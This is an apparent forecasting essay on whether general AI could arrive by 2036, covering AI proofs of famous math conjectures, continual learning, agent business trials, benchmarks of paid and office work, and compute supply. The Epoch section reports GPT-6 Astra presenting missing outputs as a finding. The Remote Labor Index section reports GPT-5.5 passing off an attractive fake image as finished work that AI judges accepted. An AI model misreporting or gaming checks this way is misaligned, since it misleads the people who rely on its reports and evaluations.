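In September 2026 Patel asked three AI researchers what the most likely reason would be if no superintelligence explosion had happened by 2036. As 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, answered that progress might require a fundamentally new method that existing AI cannot help to invent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the cycle of models impressing people at first and then seeming dull might repeat more times than anyone expected. He still thought AI might need only three or four years to surpass top experts at all intellectual work done on computers.

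O'Neill's answer suggests splitting the forecast according to whether present methods are enough:

chance by 2036 = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Here *s* is the chance that present methods suffice, *a* is the chance that a company succeeds by 2036 if they do, and *b* is the chance that, if they don't, someone finds the missing ideas and scales them up in time. The inputs below are illustrations, not published estimates.

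| | *s* | *a* | *b* | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 5% | 50% | 5% | 7% |
| Uncertain | 30% | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| Confident | 70% | 90% | 40% | 75% |

In the uncertain row, *b* could come from a 50% chance that someone finds the missing ideas by about 2032 and a 40% chance that a company then turns them into general AI before the end of 2036. Someone who can't choose between the rows and weights them equally gets 37%.

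Changing one input at a time shows where the gap comes from. If the sceptic adopts the confident person's *s*, the sceptic's estimate rises from 7% to about 37%. If the confident person adopts the sceptic's *s*, the confident person's estimate falls from 75% to about 43%. Each of the other two inputs has a large effect on only one person's estimate. Lowering *a* to 50% reduces the confident person's estimate to 47%, but raising it to 90% increases the sceptic's only to 9%, because the sceptic thinks present methods will probably fail however much money the companies have. Raising *b* to 40% increases the sceptic's estimate to about 41%, while lowering it to 5% leaves the confident person's at about 65%.

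*s* accounts for more of the gap than *a* or *b* does, but its effect depends on the difference between those two. In the uncertain row that difference is 30 points, so raising *s* by ten points adds only three points to the final chance. The AAAI respondents who doubted scaling gave a low *s*. Chollet and Sutton also give a low *s*, but their dates imply a fairly high *b*.

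## Whether AI can produce original ideas

If general AI requires ideas that nobody has had yet, its arrival date depends partly on whether AI can help find them. Many sceptics said in 2025 that AI could not, because language models recombine what people have written and fail on truly new problems. In the debate with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked whether a model could gain ideas "originarily", meaning by producing them itself rather than copying them. Such ideas need not be new to the world, since a student who reinvents a known theorem without having seen it passes this test.

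If the sceptics were right, models would do well in contests, where the problems resemble earlier ones, and badly on famous open problems, where experts have already tried the obvious combinations of known methods. Their few successes on open problems would mostly be counterexamples, which a fast computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Demski also reported that when he asked models to prove something new, the proof usually assumed what it was meant to show, and that with newer models this error was only harder to spot.

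Until 2026, the record mostly fitted the view that AI cannot produce original ideas. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the Olympiad problems models solved in 2025 were puzzles with known answers. In August 2026, Schneier and Rafi's *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* still called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", although it granted that the models were producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers.

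### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the function ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, extended to complex numbers. It states that all the zeros of this function have real part ½, except those at the negative even numbers. The zeros determine how much the number of primes up to *x* differs from a smooth formula. If the hypothesis is true, the difference is never much larger than √*x*, or about a million when *x* is a trillion.

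Anthropic's Claude first tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer and failed. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that did not work and arrived at a related theorem, that at least 67.2% of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros satisfy the hypothesis. Anthropic described the theorem as an unintended by-product that extended mathematicians' existing ideas. The number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from those approaches to a proof of the hypothesis.

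The proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November took a different route. It builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, which concerns the number of points on a curve over a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero at each of the *N* points, repeated *m* times. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repetitions, so *mN* ≤ *d* and *N* is at most *d*/*m*. More repetitions therefore give a sharper bound. The method uses derivatives to produce the repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it is hard to carry over to the primes.

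Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, makes it fairly clear who contributed what. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a comparable situation for the primes. There he and Claude examined chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link in a chain stood for a repeated zero. Claude suggested that for a sum over the prime powers up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

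Alpöge's work used one outside ingredient, a result that OpenAI's model had produced and OpenAI had published on 6 October. Alpöge's timeline begins with that result and ends on 16 November. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage wondered how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI and how much reflects access to better models, and guessed "surely some of both".

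The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker, which the proof also passed. Demski's old complaint about hidden errors therefore does not apply.

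Judging how original the proof is will take longer, because nobody fully understands it yet. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still relies on the Lean version for thirteen steps. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the move in a 2016 Go match that human experts first took for a mistake and later admired.

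Before the proof, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson said in *Grant Sanderson* (Patel, 2026) that a solution might connect two existing bodies of theory, as one would expect from a system that knows every field. He said it might instead require a "new mountain" of theory, and that an AI that could build one would surely transform much else in the economy. From Alpöge and Nuccio's description, the proof looks more like an extraordinary set of connections than a new body of theory, though the chain of theta lifts could turn out to be the start of one.

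### VP ≠ VNP and local smoothing

People contributed much less to two other results of the autumn. Leslie Valiant posed VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, in the late 1970s. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large tables, both are sums with an enormous number of terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut for computing the determinant. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size *n*.

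According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Claude's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some constant *c*. A fixed power *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds *k* log *n* for every *k*, so the bound settles the conjecture. The best known method takes roughly 2^*n* operations, so the number actually needed could be far higher than the bound. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a proof the same day with the slightly weaker exponent 5/4.

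Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated it into Lean, while researchers helped with the presentation. The two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the advance goes far beyond earlier techniques, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, but Varun Kanade of Oxford says that P versus NP will again need new methods. The overlap between the proofs might suggest that the ideas could already be derived from the existing literature, although mathematicians with the same literature had not proved the conjecture in 47 years.

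In 1991, Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which is roughly that a wave can focus extremely only for a brief time, so at a typical moment it is much less concentrated than it could be at worst. The conjecture implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, that a set containing a line segment in every direction must have full dimension. Human mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025, as 杨 (2026) recounts in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension on 18 October, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day.

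The proof depends on a new auxiliary differential equation, which the model had to come up with to answer a question about something else. That is a good part of what people mean by having an idea. However, this description comes from OpenAI, and specialists may still find a similar equation in older work.

Two days earlier, the same company's system had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, notes that experts generally believed the hypothesis and that hundreds of papers had relied on it. A system that could only repeat its training text would therefore have supported the hypothesis.

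### Thirty-two problems out of a hundred

A few famous results could be luck, or could reflect what a company chose to announce. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) therefore ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. People working with heavy AI assistance resolved some of the 32, so the count measures what AI has made possible rather than what it did alone.

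The same analysis tested the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share for the work on 372 open problems that OpenAI published on 6 October, where 78 of the results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Most of the rest were general proofs, which cannot be produced by checking individual cases.

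That release also shows how often the model failed. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and about nine in ten led to nothing it published. By OpenAI's own account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 that did. But each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. No mathematician has been productive enough to solve one in ten well-known problems at that cost.

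Roman Sauer is one of the mathematicians whose work reappeared in the release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a favourite trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. The model used this trick to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". This is recombination, which Sauer says is also how many good mathematicians work.

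Whether a result recombines existing knowledge was always a poor test of originality in mathematics. Participants in the 2025 debate spoke of the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. Every provable theorem follows from the axioms, so the complaint that a machine merely deduces things would apply to Euclid as well. Proofs differ in how far the conclusion is from the starting point and how many wrong turns there are along the way, and by that standard the sceptics expected much too little of AI.

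### Discoveries that a computer can't check

The implications for original thought are less clear where reinforcement learning has no proof checker. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Even if he is right, a great deal can't be definitely tested, including much of mathematics. Sanderson quotes a saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones make conjectures and the greatest come up with definitions.

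Patel and Sanderson's example is the search for a formula that solves fifth-degree equations. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that some expressions in four unknowns take only a few values when the unknowns trade places. The expression *ab* + *cd*, for example, takes only three values across all 24 arrangements, which reduces a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. The same approach to the fifth degree needs an expression in five unknowns that takes only three or four values, and none exists. Lagrange didn't solve the problem, but he found the right question to ask, which was about symmetry.

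About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois soon reached the same conclusion through the ideas that became group theory, which physicists and cryptographers now use constantly. A proof checker would give complete versions of both arguments the same mark, since both establish that there is no formula, even though Galois's opened up a new field. Mathematicians took about a century to appreciate that difference. Patel concludes that anything that can't be turned into a benchmark is also hard to train for, at least with current methods.

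This is the sceptics' best remaining argument, but it has weak points. The French academy rejected Galois's papers, so human judges were no quicker in his case, yet people still learned to invent good concepts. Some concepts take far less than a century to catch on, such as perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze introduced in 2011 and number theorists were using widely within a few years. A company could also reward a model for a rough substitute for depth, such as how much a new definition shortens the proofs of theorems it was not designed for. Rubinstein has already checked a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, which was posted five days after the original and is over two hundred times shorter. But shorter proofs may not mean better concepts, and a model trained this way might learn to produce clever abbreviations instead.

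Sceptics can also reply to their critics that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) quotes Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, as answering that much more efficient AI algorithms may then be "easier than expected" too. Soares's point is fair, but it assumes that better algorithms can be found by testing candidates. This is true of many improvements but may be false of the ideas Benson-Tilsen thinks are missing.

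### What is left of the claim

The broad claim that language models fail on truly new problems is wrong. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Neither Marcus nor Benson-Tilsen seems to have responded publicly to the proof by early December.

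There is less evidence against Benson-Tilsen's narrower doubt, about whether models can invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting. The auxiliary equation and the chain of theta lifts are candidates, and if they prove to be new, they meet his standard for an originary idea. But they are two tools for particular proofs, and so far nobody has built a field on either. People also chose the questions, most of them decades ago.

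An AI that never founds a field could still meet the expert panel's definition of AGI, because hardly any 90th-percentile professional founds one. That limitation would be a serious obstacle to general AI by 2036 if building it requires an insight like Galois's, rather than a clever combination of published methods that scores better on a test. The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence that AI can help find such combinations.

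If an AI produced a definition that mathematicians adopted for problems it was not made for, that would count against the remaining claim. This might take years to show. A quicker test would be to train a model only on text from before 2011, set it to work on the number theory of the time, and see whether it arrives at perfectoid spaces or something equally useful. Mathematicians already know how useful perfectoid spaces are, so they would not have to wait to judge the result.

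## Whether AI can learn on the job and handle messy work

Nearly all jobs require people to learn as they go. A new employee may be of little use in her first week but valuable six months later, because she has learned what the customers want, which colleagues to ask and which rules matter. Researchers call this ability to gain lasting skills continual learning, and language models mostly lack it. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so it is no better at a job after a year than on the first day.

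Companies can't simply keep training a model while it is in use. The same weights hold everything the model has learned, so adjusting them for one new task tends to damage performance on others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Models also have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need many examples to learn something. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since children also see and touch things, evolution has prepared their brains, and no child learns as many facts as Llama 3 did. Still, a person can often learn from a single correction, which is rarely enough for present training methods to produce a lasting skill.

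These weaknesses matter most in messy work, where the goal is vague, results take months to appear and other people are involved. Such work provides few clear examples, so an AI system that needs thousands of them makes little progress.

### Patel's dilemma and Karpathy's change of mind

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued against short timelines on the grounds that AI could not yet learn on the job as people do. AI companies were paying for large numbers of training environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this made no sense if a human-like learner was close, because such a learner would pick up Excel at work, and that AGI was not close unless such a learner was.

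Patel's main example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist will have some other small task next week. Nobody would build a training programme for every such task, whereas a person needs only a few words of explanation.

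Patel anticipated the reply that companies need these methods only until they have built an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to learn properly. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He added that an AI researcher doesn't need to be good at PowerPoint, so the companies' spending on office skills suggested that they didn't expect this either. He accepted that it is efficient to train common skills once and copy them, but said that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one employer.

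The argument is weakest where it infers what is coming from what companies buy. A company that expected a human-like learner in four years would still want a product to sell in the meantime and a fallback in case the learner never arrived. Patel also drew a milder conclusion than his argument might suggest. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years (the end of 2030 to the end of 2035), and he expected AGI within a decade or two. By November 2026 he had largely accepted the reply about automated research.

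Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, described similar problems in an interview with Patel in October 2025. He said that agents could not remember what people told them, used computers poorly and were not intelligent enough, and that fixing all this would take about a decade. He had also found coding agents little help when he wrote nanochat, a small but complete chatbot program, because its code was unlike most of the code in their training data.

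Two months later, in December, agents were writing about 80% of his code and he was writing 20%, the reverse of November. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Between October and December, agents got better at long tasks and at recovering from mistakes. That was enough to make them very useful to expert programmers, even though they still could not learn on the job. AI can therefore improve greatly while a real, even fundamental, limitation remains.

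But programming is an unusually favourable case. A software project's files serve as a written memory, since they contain nearly everything an agent needs to know, and tests show within seconds whether a change works. Many other jobs depend on knowledge that no file records, such as which regular customer is about to leave or which supplier always delivers late. Karpathy also changed his mind only about coding agents, not about the other faults on his list.

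### Shops, a café and a village of agents

Without the written memory, AI has struggled in trials in real businesses. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth $15. An employee pointed out that a staff discount was odd when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

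Models do better in simulation. In the second version of Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email and setting prices. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Both made a profit, but Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

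Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. When Anthropic lent a newer version of its shopkeeper to the *Wall Street Journal*, journalists talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt. The shop in Anthropic's own office did improve in its second phase, partly because staff had added procedures, such as making the agent look up costs before it quoted a price. People, rather than the agent, had done much of the learning from earlier mistakes.

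Andon Labs opened a small café in Stockholm in April 2026. People made the coffee, and an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Gemini, managed the café. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that none of the dishes used. Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model could work from at once. Mona had no record of earlier orders once they had dropped out of that text.

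The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, tests agents on even looser goals. Several models each have a computer, share a group chat and work for weeks on a project such as raising money for charity. The first group raised about $2,000. Its next project was an event in a San Francisco park, which 23 people attended, though at one point the agents relied on a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Members of the public could give advice in the chat, so it is hard to tell how much the agents achieved alone.

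Such trials reveal kinds of failure that no test designer would have thought of. But they measure progress poorly, because each consists of one or a few runs, usually with no human manager for comparison, and the older ones used models that are well out of date.

### Larger tests of paid and office work

The Remote Labor Index gives a better idea of how fast agents are improving. It consists of 240 freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on six projects (2.5%). By July 2026, the best agent met it on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.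 That agent was Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Anthropic's current model.

Part of the rise came from better conditions. The newer agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety did not publish results that separate the effect of these changes from the effect of better models. But an employer would use the same aids, so the 15.8% is a fair measure of what agents could do.

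One way to extrapolate is to use odds, since a share can't rise above 100%. A rate of 2.5% means odds of 1 to 39, and 15.8% means about 1 to 5.3. The odds rose about sevenfold in eight or nine months, doubling roughly every three months. Starting from July 2026, the table shows when agents would match the professional on half of the projects, and on nine in ten, if the odds kept rising at that pace or more slowly.

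| Odds double every | Half of projects | Nine in ten projects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 6 months | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 12 months | Late 2028 | Early 2032 |
| 24 months | Spring 2031 | Autumn 2037 |

Even if progress slowed by a factor of four, agents would match professionals on nine in ten of these projects well before the end of 2036. The first row is not very reliable, because it rests on two data points, one of which comes from only six projects. The last tenth of projects may also be much harder than the rest.

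The same results are evidence against extrapolating from METR's time horizon to work in general. Agents did not succeed less often on the projects that had taken the professional longer. They needed only minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which skilled people do quickly.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge ranked the models in the right order but passed GPT-5.5's work 2.9 times as often as people did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape. A judge that can't operate the 3D software has no way to notice this. If companies use AI judges to train models on messy work, the judges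 will reward attractive fakes too, so the shortage of reliable checks that held back such training remains.

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round of 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two of the six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. That was still a failure, because an editor would have rejected or revised every piece.

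In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A junior researcher might make the same error, but would probably not need to be corrected again in the next experiment.

Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short when Hong tested them in November.

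Even in programming, scores fall when the instructions leave things out. The coding company Cognition asked more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects to write realistic tasks, and they spent over 40 hours on each task. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a solution scores zero if it has any fault that would make a maintainer refuse to accept it into the project. Otherwise, its score depends on its quality.

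Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds larger tasks and more requirements that a good engineer would infer. For example, if the request describes a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the program, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and Anthropic has since reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Failed solutions score zero and no solution can score more than 100%, so the share that passes is at least as high as the average score. Fable 5.2's code was therefore good enough to merge at least about half the time.

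The gap between models also widened. The eight models that Cognition compares scored between 44% and 55% on the previous version and between 18% and 46% on the new one. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from 44% to 18%, while Opus 5.5 lost only nine points. So the strongest models do seem to be better at working out what someone wants but has not said, and this ability does not simply follow from writing correct code.

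Models' scores vary even more in simulated office work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents must keep up with changing duties and obey a company's rules for a simulated nine-hour day. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

Results also depend on how strict the marking is. Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* gives results for 50 professional tax assignments, some of which contain problems that the client has overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed on 10.8% of attempts, where passing meant meeting 95% of the requirements. That standard is reasonable, because a tax return that is 90% right may still be useless to the client, but it means scores could stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. Surge AI sells training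 data to AI companies, which gives it a reason to look for tests that models fail.

### Substitutes for lasting learning

Developers have found several ways to make up for fixed weights. The simplest is to give the model a longer context, which is the text it can work from at one time. Several models in 2026 accept about a million tokens, or 750,000 words of English. An employee who reads, hears and says 50,000 words each working day would fill that context in three weeks. Longer contexts take more computation, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. In 2025, researchers at the software company Chroma tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the text grew, even on simple tasks.

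Agents can instead write notes and read them later. Notes work well for facts and rules, such as a supplier's delivery days, and most of what an office tells a new employee would probably fit in a few hundred pages. Notes work less well for skills that people can't put into words. The biologist in Patel's story could write down everything she knows about macrophages, and a reader would still misjudge many of the dots. An agent also has to notice what is worth writing down and consult the note at the right moment. Luna, the AI shop manager, for example, needed a reminder of a policy it had written itself.

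Frequent retraining changes the model's weights. In September 2025 the coding company Cursor described how, several times a day, it updated the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, rewarding suggestions that users accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher. This is learning from experience, but it needs a vast number of users who do similar tasks and immediately show whether they are satisfied, so it would not teach a model how one laboratory prepares its slides.

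In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT and ETH Zurich went further with a method that uses a model as its own teacher. They put a worked example in the model's context, which helps it do a new task better. They then train the same model to answer that way without the example. Because the target answers are in the model's own style, the weights change less than in ordinary training and the model forgets less. It learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. However, the models were much smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers chose what to teach them, whereas an employee may have to work out for herself what she needs to learn.

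Sample efficiency has improved too. The research company Q Labs reported in March 2026 that a group of models trained on 100 million tokens could predict text as well as a single ordinary model trained on a billion, though this took much more computing. A tenfold reduction in data is small compared with the gap between Llama 3 and a child, but companies had little reason to seek such reductions while new text was plentiful.

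### Whether general AI needs it

The definitions of general AI specify what a system must be able to do, but not how it must learn to do it. An AI with excellent notes and a very long context would meet the expert panel's definition if it outperformed experienced professionals. The panel also allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, which would pay for processing a lot of context.

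AI can partly make up for slow learning by sharing what each copy learns with all the others. A thousand agents that each work for a week collect about nineteen years of experience. A company could use this pooled experience to train a good AI tax adviser, even if each agent learned far less from a case than a person would. Sharing helps less where experience is confidential or applies to only one workplace, and Patel thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is like that.

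The panel's definition of general AI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Some of these, such as managing a school or treating patients in psychotherapy, depend on what someone has learned about particular people over months or years. To do these jobs, general AI needs either continual learning or a substitute that works about as well. The café and the shops suggest that the substitutes available in early 2026 did not work that well.

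Agents are clearly getting better at messy work when it is split into separate tasks. There is much less evidence on whether they retain what they learn, because every task in the index of freelance work, FrontierCode and Epoch AI's tests starts afresh. A more informative test would give an agent and a newly hired person the same job for six months and compare how much each improved between the first month and the last.

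Until someone runs such a test, forecasts of when AI will learn as people do are mostly personal judgement. Patel and Karpathy did most to make this objection well known. Patel estimated five to ten years and Karpathy a decade, so both forecasts end in 2035. That leaves general AI by 2036 possible, but with little time to spare if progress on learning is slower than they guessed.

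## Whether money, chips and power can keep growing

Forecasts that extend the trends of the past decade depend on AI companies continuing to multiply their computing power, not just adding a fixed amount each year. In text prediction, for example, halving the avoidable part of a model's prediction error takes about a hundred times more computing power. A company that quadruples its computing power every year reaches a hundredfold increase in 3.3 years, while one that increases it by 50% a year needs more than eleven years.

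In the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, if the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of METR's time horizon. This includes the effect of better algorithms, which they assume researchers find by running experiments that also need computing power. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. They project that AI would then reach one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than without the slowdown.

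METR's horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026, and a forty-year career is about 80,000 hours. Suppose computing power quadruples every year until November 2029 and then grows by 50% a year, roughly the growth possible if spending on chips stopped rising. Each doubling of the horizon would then take 3.4 times as long as before (log 4 ÷ log 1.5).

| Horizon now doubles every | Career-length tasks without a slowdown | With a slowdown from late 2029 |
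|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Mid-2030 | Early 2032 |
| 7 months | Spring 2033 | Mid-2041 |

The slowdown matters more if AI follows the slower trend, because it would then push the arrival of general AI from well within the decade to well after it. On the faster trend, AI would be most of the way there before the slowdown began.

The rule is less certain than the arithmetic. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models and found a roughly straight line that levelled off a little at the top, but they did not call the result decisive. The time horizon has also grown faster since 2024, while growth in computing power has not sped up to match, so something else must be contributing.

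### How fast computing power is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant.

The leading companies are growing faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

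AI companies can outgrow the chip industry only by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than the chip industry. The chip industry has been relying on a similar one-off gain by moving production from phones and PCs to AI, and Wiblin expects AI to use a huge share of all chips and memory by 2030.

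### Machines, electricity and buildings

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre need about 2 million passes through an EUV machine. By his figures, one machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to nearly 600,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of chips each year therefore occupies about three and a half machines.

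Dylan Patel expected there to be about 700 chipmaking machines by the end of the decade. If they made only AI chips, they could produce enough each year to draw 200 gigawatts, ten times the capacity he expected American data centres to add in 2026. The machines therefore leave room for several more years of fast growth. After 2030 they would limit growth more tightly, because a hundred new machines a year would increase a stock of 700 by only a seventh.

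ASML has since expanded its plans. Gore-Langton reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) that the company planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If those increases apply to EUV machines, output would rise from about 70 a year to about 118, more than Dylan Patel expected for 2030. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, still expects supply to fall short of demand in both years, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), and some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030.

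Experts worry less about electricity than they used to. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that power would run short before chips did. Even so, it found that a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations would probably be possible by 2030. That is about 400 times the size of the run that produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Dylan Patel thinks chips will run short first, because power plants and data centres are much simpler to build than chip factories. Companies that can't get enough power from the grid can put gas turbines next to their data centres. But Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI expect the biggest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts each, while OpenAI's data centres had a total of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

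Larger projects also take longer to build. Amazon has built a data centre in eight months, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a timeline of four to five years for Hyperion, a Meta site of more than 1.5 gigawatts. A chip factory takes two to three years to build. Companies therefore have to commit money long before they know whether the next models will earn it back.

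### Who pays for it

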